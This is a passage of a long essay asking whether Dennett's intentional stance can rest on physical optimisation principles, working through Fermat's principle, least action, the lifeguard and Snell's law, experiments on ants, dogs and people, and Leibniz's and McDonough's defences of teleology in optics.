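# Can the intentional stance be grounded in physical optimisation principles?

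## The question and the ideas it rests on

The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People take this stance towards one another, and also towards dogs, chess programs and sometimes thermostats. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether physics supports it. Those who think it does point out that some basic laws of physics can also be written in a form where a system follows the best of the available paths. They usually illustrate this with a lifeguard choosing the fastest route to a swimmer.

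A lifeguard on a beach sees a swimmer in trouble some way along the shore. She runs faster than she swims, so her quickest route is to run further along the sand and swim a shorter stretch than she would on a straight line. Her path therefore bends at the water's edge. A ray of light passing from air into water also bends at the surface, and because light travels more slowly in water, the bent path is the quickest one between its two ends. The lifeguard's path seems easy to explain, because she wants to reach the swimmer, knows how slowly she swims, and chooses her route accordingly. As far as anyone can tell, the ray has no wants or knowledge. Yet finding the quickest route requires comparing it with other routes and knowing where it ends, and the light bends before it reaches the far end. According to lecture notes from the University of Virginia, this seemed mysterious in the 1600s, when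 Newton took light to be a stream of particles and nobody could say how a particle would work out the fastest way across.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark used the pair to argue that goal-oriented behaviour is rooted in the laws of physics. If that is right, describing a thing by its goals is more than a figure of speech. The answer depends largely on what "goal", "explain" and "optimise" mean, and people on both sides switch between meanings.

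### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) introduced his stances in *Intentional Systems* by imagining a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy that enters at the keyboard until a piece of type strikes the paper. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it a herculean and pointless labour, since a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to follow. People mostly use the physical stance when something goes wrong, for example to predict that an unplugged machine won't make a move.

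A player who knows the program can instead use the *design stance*, predicting the program's reply from its instructions while ignoring the hardware. The prediction holds only while every part works, so one dead transistor can make it wrong.

By 1971, even the people who wrote the best chess programs could no longer predict their moves by this method. The only option left was to work out which move would be best, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the machine had about the game, and to expect that move. This is the *intentional stance*. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's later essay "True Believers", gives his general procedure. One decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants based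 on what it believes.

Optimisation is already part of this recipe. In Dennett's first account, rationality meant only "optimal design relative to a goal" under a set of constraints, which makes physics look like a possible foundation. The recipe also includes information, and Dennett was careful to include misinformation. A computer with false information about its opponent's weaknesses may play a move that is reasonable given that information but bad on the board. To predict that move, the player has to know what false information the computer has.

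Dennett also treated the choice of stance as a practical one. Someone playing a chess computer may refuse to take the intentional stance and accept being checkmated, while a repairman looking at the same computer will prefer the physical stance, and neither is making a mistake. Dennett saw no further question about whether the computer *really* has beliefs, because he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. "Grounding" the stance in physics could therefore mean either explaining why the stance works on the things it works on, or showing that goals exist in nature whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention them. The argument from the light ray is meant to show the second, which is much harder to establish.

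### Causes and ends

The puzzle about the ray rests on an old distinction between two sorts of explanation. Aristotle held that a full answer to the question "why?" may cite four kinds of cause, two of which matter here. The *efficient cause* is the source of a change, and the *final cause* is what the change is for. *Aristotle on Causality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bronze statue. The statue's efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting, which the artisan has mastered. Its final cause is the statue itself, since the artisan makes the model, prepares the mould and pours the metal for the sake of the finished statue.

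Modern writers draw the same contrast in different terms. A *mechanistic explanation* accounts for behaviour by the parts, states and earlier causes that produce it step by step. A *teleological explanation* (from *telos*, Greek for "end") accounts for behaviour by the end or outcome it is directed at. One event can have both kinds of explanation. We can explain the chess computer's rook move by the instructions that ran and their order, and also by the goal of winning the game.

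A teleological explanation need not involve a mind. Aristotle cited the art of casting rather than the artisan's wishes because he wanted a model that would also apply to nature, where he saw no beliefs or desires at work. His test case was teeth, which he contrasted with rain. Rain falls because warm air rises, cools and turns to water, and if the rain happens to feed the corn, that is a coincidence. But front teeth regularly grow sharp and back teeth broad, and this arrangement regularly suits the animal's need to bite and chew. Aristotle thought coincidence could not explain so steady a connection, and concluded that the teeth grow this way for the sake of eating. He also held that the last stage of a process counts as its end only if it is in some way the best, a condition that causes trouble for the light ray.

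Someone could accept that there are ends in nature and still reject the intentional stance towards teeth, because taking that stance means attributing beliefs and desires to them, which Aristotle's final causes don't require.

### Optimisation and the principle of least action

TeachBooks' *Formal definition* describes an optimisation problem as a set of options *A*, a function *f* that gives each option a number, and a search for an option *x*₀ with the lowest number, so that *f*(*x*₀) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *A* (or the highest, with ≥, if the aim is to maximise). For the lifeguard, the options are routes, the number is travel time, and the best option is the quickest route. The definition doesn't specify how the best option comes about or whether anybody prefers it. It also allows any choice of *f*, so a long detour through deep water is the best route to the swimmer if *f* measures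 exercise and the aim is to maximise it.

A *variational principle* is a law that picks out the actual path of a physical system by comparing it with nearby possible paths. Fermat's principle, which the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat put forward in 1662, does this for light, with travel time as the quantity. For moving bodies the quantity is the *action*, written *S*. In simple mechanics it is the kinetic energy *T* minus the potential energy *V*, added up over the whole time of the motion:

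*S* = ∫(*T* − *V*) d*t*

A thrown ball shows how this works. Suppose a one-kilogram ball leaves the hand and returns to it two seconds later, and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared. We can imagine many motions that fit this description. The ball might stay in the hand throughout, float up a little way, or rise very high and return quickly. Among motions whose graph of height against time is a parabola with a peak of *h* metres, the action is (4/3)(*h*² − 10*h*) joule-seconds. Moving fast raises the action through the *h*² term, and spending time high up, where potential energy is large, lowers it through the −10*h* term. The action is 0 if the ball never leaves the hand, −32 for a peak of 4 metres, about −33.3 for 5 metres, −32 again for 6 metres, and 0 again for 10 metres. It is lowest at 5 metres, which is how high a real ball rises if it stays in the air for two seconds.

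Close to that peak the action hardly changes. Raising the peak from 5 metres to 5.1 alters the action by about 0.013 joule-seconds, while raising it from 4 metres to 4.1 alters it by about 0.25, some twenty times as much. This flatness is what physicists mean by *stationary*: small changes of path leave the quantity unchanged to first order, that is, apart from terms that shrink with the square of the change. The principle of least action is the rule that the actual motion between two fixed configurations makes the action stationary, or in symbols

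δ*S* = 0

where δ*S* stands for the first-order change in *S*.

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *A special lecture*, a chapter of his published physics course, showed why this rule gives the same motions as Newton's laws. Let *x*(*t*) be the ball's true height at time *t*, and add to it a small wobble η(*t*) of any shape, provided that η is zero at the start and at the finish. To first order the action changes by

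δ*S* = ∫(*m* (d*x*/d*t*)(dη/d*t*) − *mg*η) d*t*

Integration by parts moves the time derivative off η, and the leftover term at the two ends vanishes because η is zero there. What remains is

δ*S* = −∫(*m* d²*x*/d*t*² + *mg*) η d*t*

This has to be zero for every possible wobble, including a brief blip around any one moment, so the bracket must be zero at every moment. That gives *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*mg*, which is Newton's "force equals mass times acceleration" for a falling body.

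The same law has two forms. Newton's equation gives the ball's acceleration at an instant from the force at that instant. The action principle takes the starting point, the end point and the duration as given, and compares whole histories between them. Feynman noted that the proof covers only forces that come from a potential energy. This excludes friction, although he added that friction disappears at the microscopic level. He also noted that the word "least" is traditional, because the action need only be stationary, and a stationary value may be a minimum, a maximum or neither.

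### From an optimal path to a goal

An *optimal path* is one that scores best on some stated quantity, however it came about. If a child drags a stick across the beach and the line happens to follow the lifeguard's quickest route, the line is an optimal path even though it accomplishes nothing.

An *optimiser* is a system that tends to bring about high-scoring outcomes. A marble in a bowl is a modest example if lower positions score higher, because it settles at the bottom wherever it is released and returns there after a knock. This does not settle whether the marble has a goal. An observer can rank its positions from worse to better, but the ranking may belong entirely to the observer. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page of research notes, gives this warning about any system that moves up such an ordering, since there may be "no one" in it to say what is better or worse. The lifeguard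 is different, because it matters to her whether she arrives. An argument that grounds goals in physics has to explain how physical optimisation can lead to a system like her, to which outcomes matter.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Physicists can restate the laws of physics as optimisation.
2. The restatement is true and predictive, so it is no mere metaphor.
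3. To have a goal is to be correctly described as optimising something.
4. Therefore goal descriptions, and with them the intentional stance, rest on physics.

Tegmark comes close to asserting the first three premises. He writes that every law of classical physics has an optimising form, that this form is mathematically equivalent to the ordinary one, and that if nature is trying to optimise something, goal-oriented behaviour was "hardwired in from the start". But his definitions are narrower than premise 3. In *Life 3.0*, goal-oriented behaviour is behaviour more easily explained by its effect than by its cause, and to have a goal is to exhibit such behaviour. His first example is a football on its way to the net. He says the ball does not appear goal-oriented, because Newton's laws explain its flight most economically, and that only the player who kicked it has a goal. Air resistance aside,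 however, the ball obeys the principle of least action, so it has a goal according to premise 3. The four-step argument needs this broader definition, because without it nothing about goals follows from the optimising form of a law.

Critics have attacked every step. In *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, the philosopher David Glick objects to premise 1 because a stationary action can be a maximum as well as a minimum, so the law does not single out a best path. One objection to premise 2 goes back to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who regarded least action as a result of the laws of mechanics and denied that it was a metaphysical principle.

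Premise 3 receives the most criticism. In *Will AI create a new form of life?*, the Oxford psychologist John Richer (2021) argues that it contains a logical error. A lifeguard in a hurry will take the quickest route, but it does not follow that whatever takes the quickest route is in a hurry. Richer also argues that the end point of a physical process lies in the mind of the scientist who describes it, whereas an animal's goal lies in the animal. A third objection is that premise 3 excludes nothing, since even a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) states this objection in general form.

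Two further objections would apply to step 4 even if all three premises were true. First, the intentional stance needs beliefs and some standard of rationality as well as a goal, and an optimal path supplies neither. Second, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical study of what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, takes the stance to be optional and allows many different readings of one system as an agent. It is hard to see how the physics alone could single out one reading.

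## The lifeguard, the light ray and animals with the same problem

One equation gives both the lifeguard's best route and the path of the light ray, so the comparison looks like more than a loose resemblance. Biologists, psychologists and a mathematician have since looked for the same path in ants, people and dogs, and found that they roughly follow it, but not always.

### The quickest route to the swimmer

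Suppose the lifeguard stands 30 metres inland from a straight shoreline, and the swimmer is 30 metres out to sea and 60 metres along the shore from her. The lifeguard runs at 6 metres per second and swims at 1.5. Because her speed is constant on sand and constant in water, her quickest route is a straight line across the sand followed by a straight line through the water. She only has to choose where to enter the water.

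Let *x* be the distance along the shore, in metres, from the point directly in front of her to the point where she enters the water. Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of each stretch, and dividing by her speed gives the time in seconds:

*T*(*x*) = √(30² + *x*²)/6 + √(30² + (60 − *x*)²)/1.5

Four possible entry points give these times:

| Entry point | Running | Swimming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
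| 30 m along (straight line to the swimmer) | 7.1 s | 28.3 s | 35.4 s |
| 50 m along | 9.7 s | 21.1 s | 30.8 s |
| 53.3 m along | 10.2 s | 20.5 s | 30.7 s |
| 60 m along (directly opposite the swimmer) | 11.2 s | 20.0 s | 31.2 s |

Richard Feynman set this puzzle in his book *QED*. The quickest path is a compromise because, in his words as quoted by Nautilus, "the path of least distance has too much water in it", while the path with the least water has too much land.

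To find the compromise exactly, we look for the value of *x* at which the time is stationary, so that its derivative is zero:

d*T*/d*x* = *x*/(6√(30² + *x*²)) − (60 − *x*)/(1.5√(30² + (60 − *x*)²)) = 0

Each term contains the sine of an angle. Draw a line through the entry point at right angles to the shore, and let α be the angle between that line and her running path, and β the angle between it and her swimming path. Then *x*/√(30² + *x*²) is sin α, and (60 − *x*)/√(30² + (60 − *x*)²) is sin β. The condition becomes sin α/6 = sin β/1.5 or, for any running speed *v*₁ and swimming speed *v*₂,

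sin α / sin β = *v*₁ / *v*₂

Here the ratio is 4, and the numerical solution puts the entry point about 53.3 metres along the shore, with α about 60.6° and β about 12.6°. Going in one metre further along adds about sin α/6 seconds of running and saves about sin β/1.5 seconds of swimming. On the straight line to the swimmer, an extra metre adds 0.12 seconds and saves 0.47, so she arrives sooner if she runs further. At 53.3 metres, the time added and the time saved are both about 0.145 seconds, so a small change in the entry point no longer helps. The second derivative of the total time is positive everywhere, so this is the only such point and it is the minimum.

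Her total time also changes very little near the best entry point. If she enters the water anywhere between 50 and 57 metres along, she loses less than 0.15 seconds. An animal with the same problem can therefore miss the best point by some distance and arrive almost as soon, which makes it harder to interpret an entry point that is close to the best one.

According to *A Sharper Image* (2020), professional lifeguards say the model fits real beaches better if it divides the sand into dry and wet bands and the water into shallow and deep ones. A lifeguard moves fastest on wet sand and slowest in deep water. The quickest route then bends at three borders instead of one, and the rule about sines holds at each.

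### The same equation for light

Nothing in the derivation depends on legs or arms. If we replace 6 and 1.5 with the speeds of light in air and in water, every step goes through unchanged. Physicists usually write the speed of light in a material as *c*/*n*, where *c* is its speed in a vacuum and *n* is the material's refractive index, about 1 for air and 1.33 for water. Putting *c*/*n*₁ and *c*/*n*₂ in place of *v*₁ and *v*₂ gives

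*n*₁ sin α = *n*₂ sin β

This is Snell's law, the rule for how far light bends at a surface. A ray that strikes water at the lifeguard's 60.6° continues at about 41°. It bends less than she does because light slows by only a quarter on entering water, while she slows by three quarters.

Snell's law was found by experiment, before Fermat's principle. *Optimal Average Disk-Inspection via Fermat's Principle* (2025) points out that the law follows rigorously from the assumption that light takes the quickest path, and that this path is unique. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) notes that Fermat used this assumption to explain the law before anyone had measured the speed of light, so he had to suppose that light travels more slowly in water. The same work says that Snell's law states how things must be, whereas Fermat's principle describes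 what happens as the best of several possible worlds by some criterion. Both give the same predictions, but only Fermat's principle suggests a choice.

The lifeguard is a poor guide to moving matter, though. *Duality of the Principle of Least Action* (2021), which also traces the lifeguard to the first volume of Feynman's lectures, solves her problem using action instead of time and gets Snell's law with the ratio of speeds inverted. For paths of the same energy, the relevant form of the action is momentum added up along the length of the path. A fast stretch therefore adds more action than a slow stretch of the same length, even though it takes less time.

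A puck on frictionless ice, for example, slides at 6 metres per second towards a short, smooth ramp that runs along the line of the shore. The ramp lifts it about 1.7 metres onto a plateau, where it slides on at 1.5 metres per second. The ramp slows only the part of the motion that crosses it, so 6 sin α = 1.5 sin β, and the ratio of the sines is a quarter, whereas for the lifeguard's quickest path it is 4. To get from the lifeguard's position to the swimmer's, the puck has to cross the line only 6.7 metres along, and the journey takes about 46 seconds. The puck follows the path of least action, but that path would be a bad choice for a lifeguard because it takes some ten seconds longer than the straight line.

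So the match between the lifeguard and the ray depends on both of them minimising time. A general principle of physical optimisation doesn't determine that time is the quantity minimised. Light minimises it because of how waves combine along neighbouring routes, while the lifeguard does so to save someone from drowning.

### Ants that bend their trails

An ant colony has no member that surveys the ground as a lifeguard surveys the beach. Foragers travelling between food and nest mark the ground with a pheromone, a chemical that other workers follow and add to, and a trail builds up. In *Fermat's Principle of Least Time Predicts Refraction of Ant Trails*, Oettler, Schmid and colleagues (2013) tested whether such a trail bends where the ground changes.

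They took three colonies of the little fire ant, each with several thousand workers, and connected them to an arena whose floor was half one material and half another. Food lay in the far corner. The ants walked at about 4.9 millimetres per second on smooth plastic, 3.0 on smooth felt and 1.7 on rough felt. Three pairings of materials, two food positions and three colonies made 18 trials, each a week long. The room was dark so that the ants could not find the food by sight. The team photographed the trails every morning and used the photographs from the last three days of each trial. They also filmed the ants in each trial to measure their speeds, from which they calculated the quickest angle.

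In 17 of the 18 trials, the ants' trail bent away from the direct line toward the side that saves time, and in 15 its angle was closer to that of the quickest path than to that of the direct one. When the whole floor was plastic, five of six trails ran nearly straight, which counts against the idea that these ants simply prefer to cross borders at a steep angle.

Oettler and colleagues also report that the trails did not differ from Fermat's prediction, but their statistical test could easily have missed a moderate tendency to bend too little. Twelve trails bent less than predicted and six bent more. The test counts only the side of the prediction on which each trail falls, and with 18 trails it would have detected a difference only if at least 14 had fallen on the same side. Oettler and colleagues acknowledge that few trails reached the optimum exactly. In most trials the ants also followed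 the border between the materials for some distance, much as ants outdoors walk along the edge of a pavement.

Oettler and colleagues suggest that the ants' first trails form by chance and that quicker variants then get more reinforcement, until the trail settles near the quickest line. No ant would have to compare two routes or know where the whole trail runs. The team did not observe this early stage, so they based the suggestion on earlier experiments with short cuts.

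In *Trails of ants converge or diverge through lens-shaped impediments*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2020) put the idea into mathematical form. They placed a patch of Velcro, which slows ants down, between nest and bait at outdoor colonies of Japanese carpenter ants in Seoul. The patches were convex, like a magnifying glass seen from the side, concave, or plain bands. A convex patch is thickest in the middle, so it slows ants most on the central route, and many routes take nearly the same time. If ants take the quickest routes, as light does, they should spread out more across a convex patch. In 18 trials, the ants spread out more across convex patches than across either of the other shapes, but their spread did not clearly differ between the bands and the concave patches.

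Their model assumes that an ant on a quick route makes more trips and so lays more pheromone, which attracts more ants. Traffic on a route is then proportional to (1/*T*)^*k*, where *T* is the travel time and a larger *k* means stronger feedback. Values of *k* from 12 to 14 fitted the observations. With *k* at 13, a route that takes 10% longer than another carries less than a third as many ants. This shows that pheromone feedback could produce the optical pattern, but not that it does, because Choi and colleagues chose those values of *k* to fit the same data and filmed the ants only from 60 to 90 minutes after the start. They also saw ants turn and walk along the edge of the Velcro, which might by itself spread the ants out on a convex patch.

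### A dog, a ball and a lake

The dog experiments are much less careful. In *Do Dogs Know Calculus?*, Pennings (2003) describes throwing a tennis ball into Lake Michigan for his corgi, Elvis. They started at the water's edge. Elvis would run along the beach, enter the water before he was level with the ball, and swim to it at an angle.

Let the ball be *x* metres from the shore, and let Elvis leave the beach *y* metres before the point opposite it. If he runs at speed *r* and swims at speed *s*, the same method as before gives the quickest choice:

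*y* = *x* / √((*r*/*s*)² − 1)

Pennings timed Elvis at 6.40 metres per second on the beach and 0.91 in the water, which gives *y* = 0.144*x*. For a ball 12 metres out, Elvis should therefore enter the water about 1.7 metres before the point on the shore nearest the ball. Pennings ran after him, stuck a screwdriver into the sand where the dog jumped in, and took 35 measurements in three hours. He judged by eye that most of them lay close to the predicted line, and left a statistical analysis to others.

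The published measurements average about 0.167*x*, so Elvis tended to jump in a little early, as he did on 23 of the 35 throws. Pennings also left out the couple of throws on which Elvis swam the whole way, joking that even an "A" student can have a bad day. Those throws were the dog's clearest failures to take the quickest path.

A larger difficulty is that, by Pennings's formula, entering the water at the best point saves only 0.13 seconds over running all the way to the point opposite the ball, for a ball 12 metres out. Swimming the whole distance, from 15 metres down the beach, would take nearly 6 seconds longer. The experiment gives good evidence that Elvis avoids a long swim, but it is much less certain that he fine-tunes where he jumps in to save time, and it is hard to see how he could have learned to do so from differences of tenths of a second.

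Pennings also assumed the dog's goal before he measured anything. He took the intentional stance when he judged from Elvis's excitement and the look in his eyes that the dog wanted the ball as soon as possible and was not trying to save energy. He then used the throws to test how well Elvis's route served that goal.

Perruchet and Gallego (2006) got the same path out of a dog with no plan at all. They watched a Labrador named Salsa at a lake near Nîmes and, according to Science News' *Calculating Dogs*, proposed that at each moment a dog moves in whatever way brings it closer to the ball fastest. Far down the beach, running closes the gap quickly. As the dog comes level with the ball, running closes it more and more slowly, because the dog is now moving across the line to the ball more than along it. With *y* metres to go, running closes the gap at *ry*/√(*x*² + *y*²) metres per second, while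 swimming straight at the ball closes it at *s*. The dog should jump in when the two are equal:

*ry*/√(*x*² + *y*²) = *s*

Solving for *y* gives Pennings's formula exactly. The dog still has to sense how fast it is approaching and know roughly how fast it swims, but it never needs to consider the route as a whole.

Pennings replied with a case that the rule cannot explain. He stood with Elvis in the water, 10 to 12 feet from the shore, and threw a stick parallel to the beach. Elvis swam to land, ran along the sand and swam out again. A dog following the moment-to-moment rule would have swum straight at the stick, because swimming to land does little at first to close the gap. Elvis appeared to take the whole trip into account.

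Roland Minton and Pennings turned this into an experiment in 2007, which the mathematics writer Ivars Peterson describes in *Optimal Fetching* (2007). For a short throw parallel to the shore it is quicker to swim the whole way, and for a long one it is quicker to swim in, run and swim out. If dog and ball are both *x* metres from the beach, the two options take equal time when the throw is

*z* = 2*x*√((*r* + *s*)/(*r* − *s*))

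metres long. Elvis was taking it easy that day and ran at only 3.02 metres per second when chasing the ball, and he swam at 0.73. With *x* at 4 metres, he should have switched from one strategy to the other at 10.24 metres. Over nine throws he did switch, but somewhere between 14 and 15 metres, and he chose the slower option three times. Minton and Pennings concluded that he knows such switches "qualitatively, but not quantitatively".

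This time the error slowed Elvis down, because on a 14-metre throw swimming the whole way takes about 4 seconds longer than going ashore. He had looked close to optimal when precision made almost no difference to his time, but he was clearly off when it could have saved him several seconds. Still, he did sometimes turn away from the ball to reach it sooner, and Perruchet and Gallego's proposed rule does not explain that.

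### People with a map and time to think

People can think a route through, but *Planning routes across economic terrains* (Zhang, Maddula and Maloney, 2010) found that they do not use Fermat's rule intuitively, contrary to a passing remark in the ant paper. Twelve people traced routes with a finger across a touch screen that showed a field and a desert, with no time limit. They lost one point per centimetre in the field and three or five in the desert. They knew these rates and had practised on each terrain. On each of 300 trials, they earned the points their route saved compared with the straight one.

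Eleven of the 12 participants fell significantly short of the best route, typically earning 71% of what they could have. Only one participant improved over the session. Because the layout was symmetrical, the best route turned twice, once on entering the desert and once on leaving it. Seven participants tended to turn only once. Some of them explained afterwards that "the shortest distance between two points is a straight line". That rule works within one terrain but is a poor guide to the best route across two.

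Unlike the lifeguard, the participants were minimising a cost in money, and they got feedback only after each block of 50 trials. Their errors still bear on the intentional stance. If we assume only that they were minimising cost, we get their routes wrong, but we can explain the single turn once we add that they misapplied a rule about straight lines. Dennett's method for predicting a chess computer allows for false information of this kind, whereas Fermat's principle doesn't, because a ray of light can't be mistaken about the refractive index of water.

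People on foot may not be minimising time. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, a review, describes evidence that people will walk further to save energy, and that saving energy also explains why they turn slowly and avoid sharp corners. MIT's *Pointiest Path* reports that pedestrians in cities choose slightly longer routes if these point more directly at the destination, perhaps because this takes less mental effort than working out the shortest route. An observer who sees only the path therefore can't tell whether a walker who strays from the quickest route is failing to save time or is saving something else.

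### One path, several ways to produce it

A lifeguard can find the quickest route by thinking about it. A dog that starts at the water's edge can find it by tracking how fast it is approaching the ball, an ant colony can come close to it as pheromone builds up, and light follows it by wave motion. We cannot tell from the path alone which of these processes produced it. Someone who accepts premise 3, that to have a goal is to be correctly described as optimising something, may answer that this doesn't matter, because all four have the same goal and reach it by different means.

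The trouble with that answer is that people use the intentional stance to predict what a thing will do next, and the four behave differently as soon as the problem changes. Suppose the lifeguard in the original problem, who starts 30 metres inland, follows the dog's rule. At first she closes the gap fastest by running straight at the swimmer, so she reaches the water only 30 metres along the shore. Running along the edge still brings her closer faster than swimming would, so she turns and runs to the 52.3-metre point before going in. She takes 31.4 seconds, against 30.7 for the best route, and would have been faster running directly to the point opposite the swimmer. If she had started at the water's edge, nobody could have told her from a lifeguard who had planned the whole route. In 2006 the mathematician Leonid Dickey raised the question of dogs that start inland, in the same journal issue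 as Perruchet and Gallego, but according to Science News he had no data.

If an experimenter swaps the two floor materials under an established ant trail, the pheromone still marks the old route, and the colony has to build a new trail. Oettler and colleagues allowed several days for this in their trials. Light takes a new path as soon as the materials it passes through are rearranged. A lifeguard who hears that the tide has covered half the beach can change her route before she takes a step, if she believes what she hears.

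## The case for taking goal language about physics literally

The wave theory of light explains a ray's path without reference to its endpoint. The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that every event in nature has two explanations, one by efficient causes, like this one, and one by final causes, and he offered the laws of optics as proof. His version of the argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require light to think.

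### Leibniz's two kingdoms

By the 1690s, final causes had a poor reputation in physics. People associated them with the scholastic philosophers, one of whom explained that the sea is salty so that it won't rot and can bear the weight of ships. *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (McDonough 2009) reconstructs how Leibniz tried to bring final causes back without such excesses. In an essay of 1696, Leibniz described "two kingdoms even in corporeal nature": a realm of power, where everything has a mechanical explanation, and a realm of wisdom, where everything has an explanation by final causes. Neither realm interferes with the other.

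Optics suited his purpose because two men had already reached the same law by opposite methods. René Descartes, who published the law of refraction in 1637, derived it by comparing light to tennis balls hit through thin sheets of cloth. Fermat thought the derivation was fallacious. He instead assumed that light takes the quickest path and, to his astonishment, arrived at Descartes's law. Descartes's followers raised two technical objections to Fermat's assumption. Light reflected from a concave mirror sometimes takes the longest path available. They also believed that light travels faster in water than in air, in which case its bent path would not be the quickest.

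Leibniz answered both objections with what he called the "most determined" path. He multiplied the length of each stretch of a path by the resistance of the material there, and called the sum of these products the path's ease. He held that light takes the path whose ease no neighbouring path shares.

In a round room with a mirrored wall, 10 metres in radius, a lamp and an observer stand on opposite sides of the centre, each 5 metres from it. One ray reaches the observer by way of the point on the wall midway between them, a path of 22.4 metres. A route that touches the wall 30 degrees to the left of that point is shorter, at 21.9 metres, and has a twin of the same length 30 degrees to the right. The twins draw together closer to the middle, and the middle route has no twin. Leibniz used this merging of twins to explain why his new calculus finds such a path by setting a derivative to zero.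 The method works whether the path is the longest or the shortest. Because he wrote his principle in terms of resistance, he could use it while agreeing with Descartes's followers about the speed of light in water.

Suppose light leaves a lamp at A, strikes a flat mirror at B and arrives at C. Descartes would have started from the light's speed and direction at A and followed it instant by instant to B and on to C. Leibniz took A and C as given and used his principle to work out that the light must pass through B. In ordinary language, the light goes through B in order to reach C by the easiest reflected path.

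McDonough gives two reasons why even Leibniz's opponents agreed that this was an explanation by final causes. The light's passing through B is explained by an outcome, and the light responds to changes in its surroundings as that outcome requires. If the mirror's shape changes, the light takes a different path that is again the most determined one. We say that a bear swats at a beehive to get honey for much the same reasons. Honey is the result, and the bear would go round a fence in its way.

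Leibniz assumed much less than Aristotle. He did not rely on any inner striving in the ray or claim that the easiest path is good for it. He brought in goodness only indirectly, because he thought God had chosen the laws of nature to make the best possible world. When critics objected that a ray does not ask which route is best, he replied that a law of nature determines its path. A law about whole paths does not require light to think, just as a law about collisions does not require the colliding objects to think. He also accepted that everything in nature has a mechanical explanation, and even called such explanations deeper than those based on final causes. But he found final causes easier to use and thought they led to discoveries that would otherwise take a long time.

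The philosopher Jonathan Bennett complained that Leibniz gave the same optical example every time he made this claim. McDonough answers that Leibniz had others. A drop of one liquid suspended in another forms a sphere, the shape that encloses the most volume for its surface area. A hanging chain takes the shape that puts its centre of gravity as low as possible. In 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the curve down which a body falls fastest from one point to another. He solved the problem by treating the body as a ray of light in a material where light speeds up as a falling body does. Leibniz remarked that every part of such a curve is also the best path between that part's two ends. The curve of fastest descent is a weaker example than the drop and the chain, because a falling body follows it only on a track built in that shape.

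### McDonough's defence

The mathematics behind Leibniz's argument became very successful, but the theology that Pierre-Louis Maupertuis built on least action in the 1740s did not. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that the theology failed because nobody could give it a coherent mathematical form. Philosophers today accept variational principles as physics but mostly deny that the principles are teleological. McDonough thinks they have no good grounds for denying this, because their idea of teleology is as thin as Leibniz's.

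Critics of the literal reading could demand that a genuine goal be good for the thing that has it, but this would rule out a heat-seeking missile, which explodes when it reaches its target and whose flight most philosophers in this debate count as goal-directed. The missile's goal can't simply be that of the people who fire it, since a missile that hits a friendly plane homes in on it in exactly the same way. The demand would also hamper biologists, who need to be able to find out what a bear is after without first settling what is good.

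Critics could say that only things with minds have goals. That would exclude plants that grow crooked to reach the light and hearts that pump to circulate blood. It would also make it circular to explain minds in terms of goal-directed behaviour, as some philosophers hope to do.

Critics who accept a thin idea of teleology therefore have to find some other difference between a missile and a ray. Bennett appeals to common sense, arguing that water poured into a pool moves so that its surface ends up flat, yet nobody sees a purpose in that. On McDonough's reading, Leibniz could accept that the water's movement can also be explained by final causes. People believed this for centuries, and intuition has often been wrong about physics.

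The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel proposed a more exact test. Under it, a goal-directed process must show plasticity, reaching the same end from different starting points, and persistence, making up for disturbances. It must do so in a range of possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. McDonough argues that light meets these requirements, although his argument takes the end of the ray's path as given. Nagel's final requirement is that the variables involved be independent, meaning that, apart from the goal-directed process itself, the laws of nature allow them to take any combination of values. A ball in a bowl fails this requirement because its displacement fixes the force that pushes it back. McDonough concedes that light and all of Leibniz's other examples fail it too.

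He asks why anyone should accept the condition. Nagel imposed it because otherwise nearly every process would count as goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Leibniz wanted that result, so for him it was no objection. It is a larger problem for anyone who wants to ground the intentional stance, because people use that stance selectively. If rays and lifeguards both have goals in Leibniz's sense, some other difference between them must explain why it is useful to ask what a lifeguard believes.

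Bennett's last argument concerns an imaginary lake in the Yukon. Lilies that cannot survive under water grow just above its surface, and shellfish that cannot survive in air live just below. In wet years the lake spreads and loses more water by evaporation, and in dry years it shrinks and loses less, so its level never rises to the lilies or falls to the shellfish. One could say that the lake acts to protect its wildlife. Bennett calls this explanation fraudulent, because a single mechanical explanation covers exactly the same facts. If he is right, the fact that Newton's equation can replace the principle of least action might likewise count against teleology.

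McDonough replies that a less useful explanation need not be a fake one, and that variational principles are very useful because they keep the same form in any coordinates and unify separate laws. He also argues, more convincingly, that the story about the lake fails because the lake's level would behave the same way if all the wildlife died. He thinks Leibniz's examples do better on this point, since a hanging chain takes a new shape when someone replaces some of its links with heavier ones. But the two cases are not quite parallel, because killing the wildlife removes the supposed goal, while changing the links only alters the conditions under which the chain pursues its goal.

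### Planck's photons

Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, ranked the principle of least action above even the conservation of energy. Conservation usually leaves more than one possibility for what a system might do, but Planck held that, for reversible processes, least action fully determines what the system will do. *The Principle of Least Action as the Logical Empiricist's Shibboleth* (Stöltzner, 2002) attributes the principle's revival around 1900 to the fact that it brought mechanics, electrodynamics, thermodynamics and relativity into one form. Planck came to see it as the formal expression of his belief that physics is converging on a true picture of the world.

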